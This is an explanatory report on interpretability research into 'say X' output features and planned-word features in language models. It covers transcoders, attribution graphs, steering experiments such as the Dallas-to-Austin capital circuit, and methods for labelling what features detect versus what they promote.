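# "Say X" features and planned-word features in language models: operations, intentions or concepts?

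## How features are extracted and traced to an output

Large language models write text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In the field of mechanistic interpretability, researchers examine a model's internal numbers to try to work out how it arrives at each token. They describe models in terms of features, which are learned units that are usually inactive and become active on a recognisable kind of text or computation, such as a mention of Texas.

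A "say X" feature, or output feature, is best described by the token or class of tokens it makes more likely as the next output, such as the name of a capital city. A planned-word feature represents one specific word, is active well before the model writes that word, and influences whether the model writes it. The best-known example is a feature for the rhyming word at the end of a line of verse. Whether these features are best classed as concepts, operations or intentions is an open question, and the answer affects what an auditor may conclude from finding one active.

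Much of the evidence about both kinds of feature comes from one method, described in two companion papers that the AI company Anthropic published in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) develops the method, largely on a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's commercial model released in October 2024. The researchers replace part of the model with a substitute that is easier to interpret, trace how the substitute's units contribute to a particular output, and then test the result on the original model.

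### Inside a transformer

The models in question are all transformers. A transformer first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which is a list of numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream at that token's position: a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. To "read" here is to take the vector as input, and to "write" is to add something to it. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, layer $l$ makes two additions at token position $t$:

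$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\big(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\big)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\big)$$

The attention layer makes the first addition, which moves information between positions. Each attention head $h$ computes a set of weights over the current and earlier tokens, called its attention pattern, and uses them to bring linearly transformed copies of those tokens' vectors to the current position. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer makes the second addition, using only the vector at the current position. It passes that vector through many neurons, each applying a nonlinear function, and adds the result back.

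After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. Each token $v$ has its own unembedding vector $u_v$, and its score, called the logit, is the dot product of $u_v$ with the final residual stream after rescaling (normalisation). Another function then turns the logits into probabilities. The layers only add to the residual stream, so the final vector is the sum of everything the embeddings, attention heads and MLPs added. The tracing method depends on each logit therefore being a sum of separate contributions.

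### A feature's two halves

Neurons are the obvious units to trace, but a single neuron often activates on many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to smear each concept across several of them. Dunefsky and colleagues worked around this with transcoders, which are wide, sparse substitutes for MLP layers. A transcoder takes the MLP's input $x$ and computes

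$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry $z_i$ is the activation of one feature. There are usually far more features than there are numbers in $x$: the transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used on the open Qwen-3 models have 163,840 features at each layer. Training minimises

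$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda_1 \|z(x)\|_1$$

The first term penalises differences between the transcoder's output and the real MLP's. The second penalises feature activity, which keeps most features at zero on any given token, and $\lambda_1$ sets the balance between the two.

Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the feature's encoder vector, $e_i$. Its dot product with the input, plus a bias, determines whether the feature activates and how strongly. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder vector, $d_i$, which the feature adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. The training objective doesn't force the two vectors to point the same way, so a feature can respond to one thing and promote another.

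Researchers label a feature by judgement, using the passages on which it is most active and the tokens whose unembedding vectors have the largest dot products with its decoder vector. In a blind test on one layer of the small model Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a recognisable pattern in 41 of 50 randomly chosen features from a transcoder and 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder, an older tool that reconstructs a model's internal state instead of imitating what a layer does to it.

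Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer, as before, but each has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output at its own layer and at every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell}$ holds the feature activations at layer $\ell$, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output. JumpReLU gives zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. The training objective again combines reconstruction error, now summed over layers, with a penalty on feature activity.

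Cross-layer transcoders have the extra decoders because successive layers often amplify the same content. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at layer 1. The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

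### From a feature to a logit

Leaving out normalisation, the direct effect of an active feature $i$ on the logit of token $v$ is its activation times the dot product of two fixed vectors:

$$\Delta\,\text{logit}_v = a_i\,(d_i \cdot u_v)$$

For a cross-layer feature, $d_i$ is the sum of its decoder vectors over all the layers it writes to. Suppose a feature has activation 4 and its decoder vector has a dot product of 0.5 with the unembedding vector for "Paris". The feature then adds 2 to the logit for "Paris", which multiplies the odds of "Paris" against any token whose logit the feature doesn't change by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Adding the same amount to every logit would not change any probabilities, so Hanna and Ameisen subtract the mean unembedding vector from $u_v$ before taking the dot product.

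The formula covers only what the feature writes directly into the final residual stream at the position where the model makes its prediction. Much of a feature's influence may instead pass through attention heads and later features, and measuring that influence requires a graph.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows, for one prompt and one output token, how much each active feature directly adds to later features and to the output. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues run the real model on the prompt and record its internal values. They then replace each MLP output with the transcoder's reconstruction plus an error term equal to whatever the reconstruction missed. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the real model, but only on that prompt.

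Freezing the attention patterns removes the remaining nonlinearities between one feature and the next. Each feature's input is then a plain weighted sum of what came before it, and the edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

that is, the source's activation times a weight. When both features sit at the same token position and the path between them runs only through the residual stream, the weight for a per-layer transcoder is the dot product $d_s \cdot e_t$, which is the same for every prompt. When the features sit at different positions, the path runs through attention heads, and the weight includes whatever transformation the frozen heads apply. In general $w_{s \to t}$ is a sum over all such paths. The edges coming into a feature add up to its input before the activation threshold, so in this restricted sense the graph accounts for the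 whole of the feature's activity.

Besides features, the graph contains nodes for the prompt's tokens, the candidate outputs and the error terms. Error nodes influence later features through outgoing edges, but nobody can interpret them. They have no incoming edges, so nobody can trace them further back either.

A raw graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges entering each node to sum to 1, which gives a matrix $M$. The sum

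$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

then measures how much each node influences each other node along paths of every length. With the default settings Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence on the output, and the edges that carry about 98% of what remains. This cuts the number of nodes roughly tenfold, but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

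In the last step, researchers manually group features with similar roles into "supernodes". For example, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to it in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, all that matters about them is that the word starts with D, so the researchers treat them as one unit. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered the range of cases they needed. The diagrams in published work therefore partly reflect the researchers' judgement about which differences matter.

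Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a free library with a web interface. In *circuit-tracer* (2025), Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues describe its use on open models of up to 14 billion parameters.

### Testing a graph on the real model

The graph describes the replacement model, which could produce the same output as the real model through different computations. The graph is therefore a hypothesis about the real model until someone intervenes on that model and sees the predicted change.

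Steering means adding, strengthening or suppressing a direction or feature inside a running model to see what changes. For a per-layer transcoder, the experimenter takes the feature activations $z$, changes the chosen entries to get $z'$, and adds $W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$ to the MLP's output. Setting an entry to zero removes the feature's contribution. Researchers often set it to a negative multiple of its original value instead, because zeroing it frequently has little visible effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so an intervention has to overcompensate. In the acronym example, reversing the sign of the single "say _A" feature barely changed the output, but doing so at five times the strength had a noticeable effect.

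Activation patching replaces a model's internal state with the one from a run on another prompt. A related test transfers only chosen features. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model about the capital of the state containing Dallas, suppressed the "Texas" features, and activated "California" features taken from a similar question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

Cross-layer features write to many layers, so adding their decoder vectors one layer after another during a run risks counting the same effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues instead compute the altered MLP outputs once, fix them at those values up to a chosen layer, and let the rest of the model respond. They call this constrained patching, which this report treats as a form of steering. Some confirmations become trivial under this method. If the graph has feature A exciting feature B, and B exciting C, then suppressing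 A will lower B almost by construction. The informative results are the effect on C and, above all, the change in the model's output, which Lindsey and colleagues regard as the most important check.

Graphs and interventions agree fairly well at short range. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. When they disturbed the real and replacement models in the same way, the responses were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match in direction), but the discrepancies compounded over further layers. Short chains of features close to the output are therefore better supported than long ones.

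### How much the graphs leave out

Without error terms, the replacement model is only a rough copy of the original. The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features, matched that model's most likely next token on about 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than ordinary text, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those on which the model was right but less than 80% confident. A local replacement model matches the original exactly, but this depends heavily on its error nodes, which can dominate on unusual inputs. When the researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost every node on the scrambled text was an error node, and they could not find where the refusal came from.

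Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their published cases as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates on a particular prompt but not that it operates on others. In a later review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare a graph to an execution trace. It can show how a model computed 57 + 39, but not directly how the model adds numbers in general.

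Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph also doesn't explain why a head attended where it did. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", but the graph for this prompt contains little more than an edge from the first "Sally" to the output. It doesn't show how the model picked out that earlier token. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) partly filled this gap by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two positions involved. They found a "name of aunt or uncle" feature on "Sally", and when they removed it from the relevant heads' calculation, the model offered generic aunts' names instead. Their extension explains individual scores better than it explains why one position receives more attention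 than others, and it loses the exact linearity of the original graphs.

The features themselves are also open to doubt. *Circuit Tracing* warned that a cross-layer transcoder has a different causal structure from the model it imitates. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem on a toy model whose mechanism is known. The transcoder can rewrite a computation of several steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts, which matches the model's behaviour but hides the intermediate steps. This is a serious concern for any claim about such steps, including planned words, that rests on a graph alone.

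Features found by per-layer transcoders may not correspond to anything in the model. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 of these transcoders on open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, looking for features whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single MLP neuron. Such features account for around half of all feature activations in late layers, and they tend to reappear when the transcoder is retrained from a different random start. The remaining features vary more between training runs and track the MLP's computation less closely, although many are interpretable. Ameisen and colleagues find output features mostly in late layers, so many "say X" features may correspond to individual neurons. Those features would be more closely tied to the model's computation than most transcoder features are. However,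 Shabalin and Piotrowski did not sort features by role or test the transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

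## "Say X" features: what they do and how they were found

Ameisen and colleagues found two sorts of feature easy to label: output features and input features. They call an output feature "say X", where X is whatever the feature promotes. Input features activate on particular tokens, such as "digital" and its variants, and are common in early layers. Features in the middle layers are usually more abstract and harder to label.

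One feature in the 18-layer research model activates partway through the Dutch surname Mesdag, Riksdag (the Swedish parliament) and Aquadag (a conductive coating), in each case just before the token "dag". These words have little in common except their ending. The feature also raises the logit for "dag" more than that of any other token. Ameisen and colleagues labelled it "say 'dag'", which is shorter and more accurate than any description of the words that activate it.

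### One token or a whole class

X can be a single token, as in "say Austin", or a class of tokens, as in "say a capital". Even the one-token labels involve some judgement. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues included a feature that activates on landmarks in central Texas in their "say Austin" group. Someone studying how the model processes a travel guide might reasonably call it a landmarks feature. For the prompt the researchers were tracing, its relevant property was that it promoted "Austin" more strongly than any other token.

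Class features are harder to interpret. One feature in the "say a capital" group simply promotes the names of various US state capitals. Another mainly promotes the capitals of countries, although it is most active on lists of US states and their capitals. A third feature's top outputs look like unrelated tokens, but it often activates right before the name of a country's capital, such as Paris, Warsaw or Canberra. Ameisen and colleagues had similar trouble interpreting a feature in the 18-layer model that promotes the names of sports. One of its top tokens is "lac", which makes sense only as the start of "lacrosse". The token that follows the feature's activation often isn't a sport, though a sport would usually be plausible there.

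For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues also consider a feature's position in the attribution graph before calling it an output feature. The list of promoted tokens is least informative for early-layer features, which affect the output mostly through later features.

When X is a class of words, a "say X" feature promotes the whole class, and something else has to pick the word within it. To take some invented numbers, suppose a model's only candidates for the next word are "Austin", "Albany" and "located", all with a logit of 0, so that each has a probability of one third. A "say a capital" feature then adds 3 to the logits of both cities, which multiplies the odds of each city against "located" by $e^3$, or about 20. The two cities rise to 49% each and "located" drops to 2%. If a "say Austin" feature then adds 3 to the logit for "Austin" alone, its odds against each of the other words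 also rise by a factor of about 20, and the probabilities become 95% for "Austin", 5% for "Albany" and 0.2% for "located".

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The best-studied "say X" features come from a one-line prompt about Dallas. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin" at a probability of 98%. A person would answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A model might instead have memorised the completion from a similar sentence in its training data. Lindsey and colleagues traced the model's computation on this prompt to see which it was doing, and their graph contains evidence of both.

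One route starts at the word "capital". Several features are active on the word itself, and others respond to the idea more generally, including in Chinese, Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian text. Together they activate the "say a capital" features. A parallel route starts at "Dallas", whose features activate a group of Texas features, which are also partly activated by features for the word "state". Each Texas feature represents some context related to Texas, but none is specific to Dallas or Austin. The researchers treat the group as representing the state.

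The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both raise the logit for "Austin" directly, and both also activate the "say Austin" features, which raise it further. An edge also runs directly from the "Dallas" features to the "say Austin" features, bypassing "Texas". So the model does reason in two steps on this prompt, but a more direct association between the two cities also contributes.

To test this account on the real model, the researchers suppressed five of the groups one at a time, setting each to minus two times its original activation. The table shows the model's most likely next tokens after each suppression.

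| Group suppressed | Most likely next tokens |
|---|---|
| None | Austin 98% |
| "say a capital" | Texas 76%, located 4%, Houston 3%, Austin 1% |
| "capital" | Texas 66%, the 6%, larger 3% |
| "Dallas" | Albany 34%, Sacramento 33%, Springfield 3% |
| "Texas" | no token above 11%; located 8%, not 7%, Austin 6% |
| "state" | Austin 91%, the 1%, Texas 1% |

When its "say a capital" features are suppressed, the model still identifies Texas but answers with the state instead of its capital. Suppressing the "capital" features, one step earlier on the same route, has nearly the same result. When "Dallas" is suppressed, the model still names a state capital, but for the wrong state. The activity of the other feature groups is consistent with these results. Suppressing "Dallas" reduced the "Texas" and "say Austin" features to zero but barely changed "say a capital". Suppressing "capital" reduced both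 groups of "say" features to 5% of their usual activity or less, while "Texas" remained active.

For "Texas", the probabilities scattered over words like "located" and "not" instead of shifting to the capital of another state, as they did for "Dallas". "Austin" kept a probability of 6%, and the "say Austin" features kept about a fifth of their usual activity. The shortcut from Dallas could account for what remained, as could Texas-related information that the transcoder failed to capture. The "state" features were nearly dispensable.

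Suppression is weaker evidence than swapping, because damaging almost any important part of a model will make it lose the right answer, while a swap should produce a specific new one. When the researchers replaced "Texas" with "California", as described in Section 1, the model gave "Sacramento" a probability of 97%. They then repeated the swap with places less and less like a US state.

| Features put in place of "Texas" | Strength | Top answer |
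|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople 93% |

In all five cases the researchers changed only which place was represented and left the "capital" and "say a capital" features unchanged. The same features could therefore help to produce the capital of a state, a province or a former empire. Places that aren't US states needed four times the intervention strength. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for those places fit less naturally into a mechanism that the prompt has already set up for states.

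Ameisen and colleagues' graph for a simpler prompt in the 18-layer model has a similar layout. Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model answers "basketball" with 65% confidence. In the graph, the words "plays" and "sport" lead to "say a sport" features, which promote basketball, football and other sports. Features for Jordan lead to basketball-related features, which promote "basketball" and inhibit "football". When the researchers suppressed either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" group, the logit for "basketball" changed a lot and the other group changed comparatively little, as expected if the two paths run in parallel.

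### Spelling an acronym in one token

In the capital example, one class feature combines with information about a place. The acronym example from Section 1, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", has more layers of "say" features, some of which feed into others. The 18-layer model gives "DAG" a probability of 99%. The model's tokenizer marks capitals with a separate symbol, so the output token is "dag", which also ends "Mesdag" and "Riksdag". Because "dag" is a single token, the model has to get all three letters right at once. Unlike planned-word features, none of the features here hold a word for later use.

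The words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each contribute a letter. Attention heads carry information about them to the final position, where it activates features for a letter in a particular place: "say D_", "say _A" and "say _G", where the underscore stands for any other letter. The features for "D" and "A" also feed a "say DA_" group. All of these feed the "say DAG" feature, which promotes the output "DAG". Each word also has a direct edge to the output through attention heads alone.

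The model also has to represent that an acronym is called for and that the N is already written. Features for being inside an acronym and for an N at the start of one also push towards "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to, which their method does not explain.

The published graph lists the inputs to the "say DAG" feature, and no single letter dominates. On the graph's scale, the largest positive contributions in the listing are 0.068 from a "say D_" feature, 0.065 from "say _A", 0.058 from "say DA_" and 0.049 from "say _G". Two error nodes, which represent input that nobody can interpret, add 0.040 each, nearly as much as "say _G". The largest contribution in magnitude is negative, at −0.153, and comes from an early feature for an "n" at the start of a word. The simplified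 diagram shows three paths into the feature and leaves out this negative input.

When the researchers reversed the sign of the "Group" features, "DAG" fell from 99% to 1% and "ADA" rose to 85%. "DAM", "DAN", "DA" and "DAQ" shared most of the rest. All of these contain "DA", so the intervention removed the G and left the other two letters. The replacements also fit one of the surviving features, in the "say DA_" group. That feature is active before the "DA" in strings such as "SEDA" and "ERDA", and the tokens it promotes most strongly include "ada", "da" and "dam".

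This intervention, at minus one times the original activation, was milder than the ones on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it changed the answer in a predictable direction, so it is decent evidence that the letters have separate sources. But the evidence comes from only one prompt, which used an invented organisation's name, in a small model.

### Earlier work on output-side units

Before attribution graphs existed, researchers had noticed units best described by their outputs. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) described neurons in early layers that assemble tokens into words, and neurons in late layers that turn words back into tokens. They called the second process retokenization. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva and colleagues (2022) broke the output of each feed-forward (MLP) layer into the vectors that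 its individual neurons add. Many of these vectors promote a recognisable set of words when projected onto the vocabulary.

Gurnee and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used a similar comparison to identify prediction neurons, whose output weights raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens, and suppression neurons, which lower the logits of such a set. A prediction neuron is very close to a "say X" feature. Attribution graphs added information about which earlier features activate such a unit on a given prompt.

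### The same circuit in other models

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether "say X" units are visible among ordinary neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. If they are, finding the Dallas circuit may not require a transcoder. Neurons are part of the model itself, so working with them avoids a transcoder's reconstruction errors.

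For the question about Dallas, their automatic tracing picked out 257 neurons that contributed substantially to the answer. The researchers chose 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written beforehand. The 23 fell into the same six groups as in Claude 3.5 Haiku: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The "say a capital" group has four neurons, in layers 17 to 23. The "say Austin" group has three, in layers 30 and 31, the last two in the model, and one of them is described only as words ending in "un". The class features come before the one-token features here too.

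The researchers selected the 23 neurons by hand and knew which groups the earlier work had found, which makes the match less striking. The steering results are stronger evidence. Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4, and this changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "state" group had also made little difference in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made Llama name the capitals of other states, which Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't do.

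They then took the most influential "say a capital" neuron, in layer 23, and varied its activation from zero to twice its normal value on 50 similar questions. For most of them, this could flip the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". Claude 3.5 Haiku made the same substitution when its "say a capital" features were disabled. The same result in two models from different companies, with different units and over many prompts, is probably the best evidence that "say a capital" describes a real step in the computation.

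However, a label doesn't guarantee such an effect. In the same team's *ADAG* (2026), software groups the neurons and writes the labels. When the researchers steered a group labelled "capital city first token" on the Dallas question, "Texas" became the top answer at 93.4%. Steering a group with the very similar label "capital city initiation" left "Austin" on top at 87.9%. Many other groups in the graph, with labels about other states and their capitals, hardly affected the output.

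*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also gives broader evidence for the "Texas" half of the circuit. An automated pipeline searched the graphs of 100 two-step questions about capitals for the intermediate place, which was a US state in half the questions and a country in the other half. It found a matching group of features in 97 graphs. Human reviewers found suitable features that the pipeline had failed to group in two of the other three graphs, and none in the last. The two-step route is therefore common on questions of this form, but these results don't test the "say" features.

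In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) gave an explicit rule for what counts as a "say X" feature. They used Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and a public cross-layer transcoder for it. A feature that is most active on "is" in a single prompt could be detecting that word or promoting whatever comes next. To tell which, they tested each feature on four or five extra prompts with similar wording but different content.

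For example, one feature in layer 20 peaks on "is", just before the answer, on the original Dallas prompt. On the extra prompts it peaks on "is", "the" or "as", and its strongest activation by far is on "the" immediately before "capital". Because the peaks fall on different function words, the pipeline labels the feature "Say (capital)". To count as a "say X" feature, a feature must peak consistently on function words and be in layer 7 or later. The pipeline takes X from the nearest relevant content word within seven tokens.

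This test differs from the one Ameisen and colleagues used because it is based only on where a feature activates, not on which logits it raises. A feature that activates before a token usually makes that token more likely, but some make it less likely. A label from this pipeline is therefore a reasonable guess about a feature's effect, but it still needs checking.

The study is also a source for the claim that "say X" features sit late in the network. An earlier version, from November 2025, compared the features active on two capital questions with different cities. The 25 features that carried over from one question to the other were at layer 6.3 on average. The 14 that did not, most of them "say X" features, were at layer 16.4 on average. "Say X" features would be expected not to carry over, since a feature for writing "Austin" is of little use when the answer is Sacramento. But the comparison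 covers only one pair of prompts, 16.4 is the average for all 14 features, not just the "say X" ones, and the rule excludes anything before layer 7. The positions of the neurons in Llama are better evidence, because Arora and colleagues did not use layer as a criterion.

The 2026 version adds swap experiments on all 2,450 ordered pairs of US states. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo suppressed labelled features for one state's question and amplified the corresponding features for the other's. They counted a swap as successful when the model's continuation contained the start of the new capital's name. When they chose the best combination of groups and the best strength for each pair, 72.8% of swaps succeeded. The success rate was 0.7% for equal numbers of random features from the same layers, with the same kind of search over strengths, and 4.2% for features chosen only for their high influence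 in the graph.

The success rate depended heavily on which groups of features they steered. At the standard strength, steering the features for the city in the question worked in only 8.3% of cases. Steering the state features worked in 24.1%, the capital features in 19.8%, and both together in 43.6%. Adding the city features to that pair lowered the rate to 31.5%. So the features for the city the model had read about were the least useful for redirecting it. However, the capital groups mix "say" features with ordinary features for the capital's name, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect comes from each.

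Birardi and Paulo tested four kinds of question, about capitals, books, products and paintings. In three of the four, random features pushed down the original answer more than the labelled features did, without steering the model towards any particular answer. Losing "Austin" in the Dallas experiments is therefore weak evidence about what a group of features does. The answers that replaced it are more informative. The model answered "Texas" when the "say a capital" features were suppressed, and "Sacramento" when California replaced Texas.

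## Telling what a feature detects from what it promotes

A feature's encoder vector determines what it detects, and its decoder vector determines what it promotes. Most labels describe only one of these. For example, "Texas" describes the kind of context a feature detects, while "say Austin" describes the output a feature promotes.

A feature labeled "say X" may not promote X. When the "say 'dag'" feature from Section 2 becomes active, the model hasn't written "dag" yet, so the feature must be responding to earlier text that makes "dag" likely. Another feature could respond to the same text and have no effect on the next token, or even make "dag" less likely. A "say X" label therefore also needs evidence that the feature makes X more likely.

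### Labels based on activating text

Researchers who label features in bulk usually start from the text that activates them. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) calls this method MaxAct. The researcher runs the model over a large collection of text, records the feature's activation on each token, and picks out the passages where the feature activates most strongly. A second language model then describes what the tokens with the highest activations in these passages have in common.

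A "say X" feature is most active on the token before X. If X can follow many different words, those words may have nothing in common, in which case the describing model can give only a vague summary of the topic.

*Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a feature from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing and labelling features. The feature, from a layer 20 transcoder for Gemma-2-2B, is most active just before the number 8. With the older labelling method, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled it "citation numbers". Lin's newer method also gives the labelling model lists of the tokens that came right after the most active ones and the tokens that the decoder promotes most. If the following tokens show a pattern, the model must write "say" followed by the pattern. Here every following token was an 8, so the label became "say 8". Neuronpedia uses this method for layers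 16 to 25 of its Gemma-2-2B transcoders and shows the labels by default in attribution graphs.

The new label is better, but it is still based on where the feature is active. The tokens that this feature's decoder promotes most are unrelated to the number 8. The feature might raise the probability of "8" through later features, or it might only detect places where an 8 is likely. Lin also warns that the method may miss subtle patterns across longer passages, because the labelling model often receives lists of tokens without their full context.

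### Reading the decoder and amplifying the feature

Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two ways to describe the output side. Vocabulary projection, or VocabProj, needs only the model's weights:

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(d_i)$$

The rows of $W_U$ are the unembedding vectors, so the entry of $w$ for token $v$ is the dot product $d_i \cdot u_v$ from Section 1, apart from the normalisation. A language model receives the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a description.

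Some features have decoders that don't promote any specific X, so the label "say X" doesn't fit them. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024) sorts the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by the statistical shape of their decoder projections. Its prediction features promote a class of tokens, large or small. Its partition features weakly promote about half the vocabulary and suppress the other half, depending on capital letters and spaces. A search that selects features by decoder projection will also, by design, find only those that promote tokens directly.

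The other method, TokenChange, requires running the model. The researchers record its logits on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, then run it again with the feature held at a high value. They average the change in each token's logit over all positions, and a language model describes the 20 tokens whose logits rose most and the 20 whose logits fell most. Unlike VocabProj, this captures effects that pass through later layers. However, it activates the feature in contexts where it would normally be inactive, so the effects may not be typical.

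The researchers compared these methods with MaxAct on 12,160 features from four models: Gemma-2 2B, GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Most were SAE features and the rest were neurons. Each description faced two tests:

- In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the sentences meant to activate it.
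- In the output test, the model under study continued open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with the feature amplified. It did the same with each of two random features amplified instead. A judge model then had to pick the set of texts that matched the description, which it would do a third of the time by guessing.

MaxAct generally did better on the input test, and the output-side methods did better on the output test, often by margins of up to 15–30%. Combining the methods usually gave the best results on both. On the output test, the best descriptions reached about 66% for residual stream features but only 45–50% for MLP features. Transcoder features also approximate MLP outputs, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how well these methods would describe "say X" features in attribution graphs.

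Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the MaxAct (input) and VocabProj (output) descriptions of 100 Gemma features by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description, and in 13% the two had no clear relation. In the remaining 23%, they described different aspects of the feature that made sense together. One such feature is active on text about competition in business and finance, and promotes words about war. It apparently helps the model write phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither description alone would suggest.

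### Scoring the two sides

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give each feature an input score and an output score. Both use $L$, the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder promotes most. For the input score, the researchers take at least 20 sentences that activate the feature and collect the most active token from each in a set $T$. The score is the share of these tokens that are also in $L$:

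$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|}$$

A high score means the feature promotes the same tokens it detects. A "say X" feature should score close to zero, because it is active before X and not on X itself.

For the output score, they amplify the feature strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at whichever token in $L$ the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, then

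$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

Gemma's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, so the factor in brackets is almost exactly 1 for any token the model is at all likely to write. The score is therefore close to the probability that the feature can give to one of its own top tokens.

Two of their examples show why a decoder projection isn't enough for a "say X" label. A feature in layer 8 has variants of "primary" as its top five tokens, and a feature in layer 22 has variants of "hair", so by projection alone, "say primary" and "say hair" would be equally good labels. But the "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model mostly repeated the word "school", as if it had just read "primary". The "hair" feature has an input score of 0 and an output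 score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it made the model write about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both.

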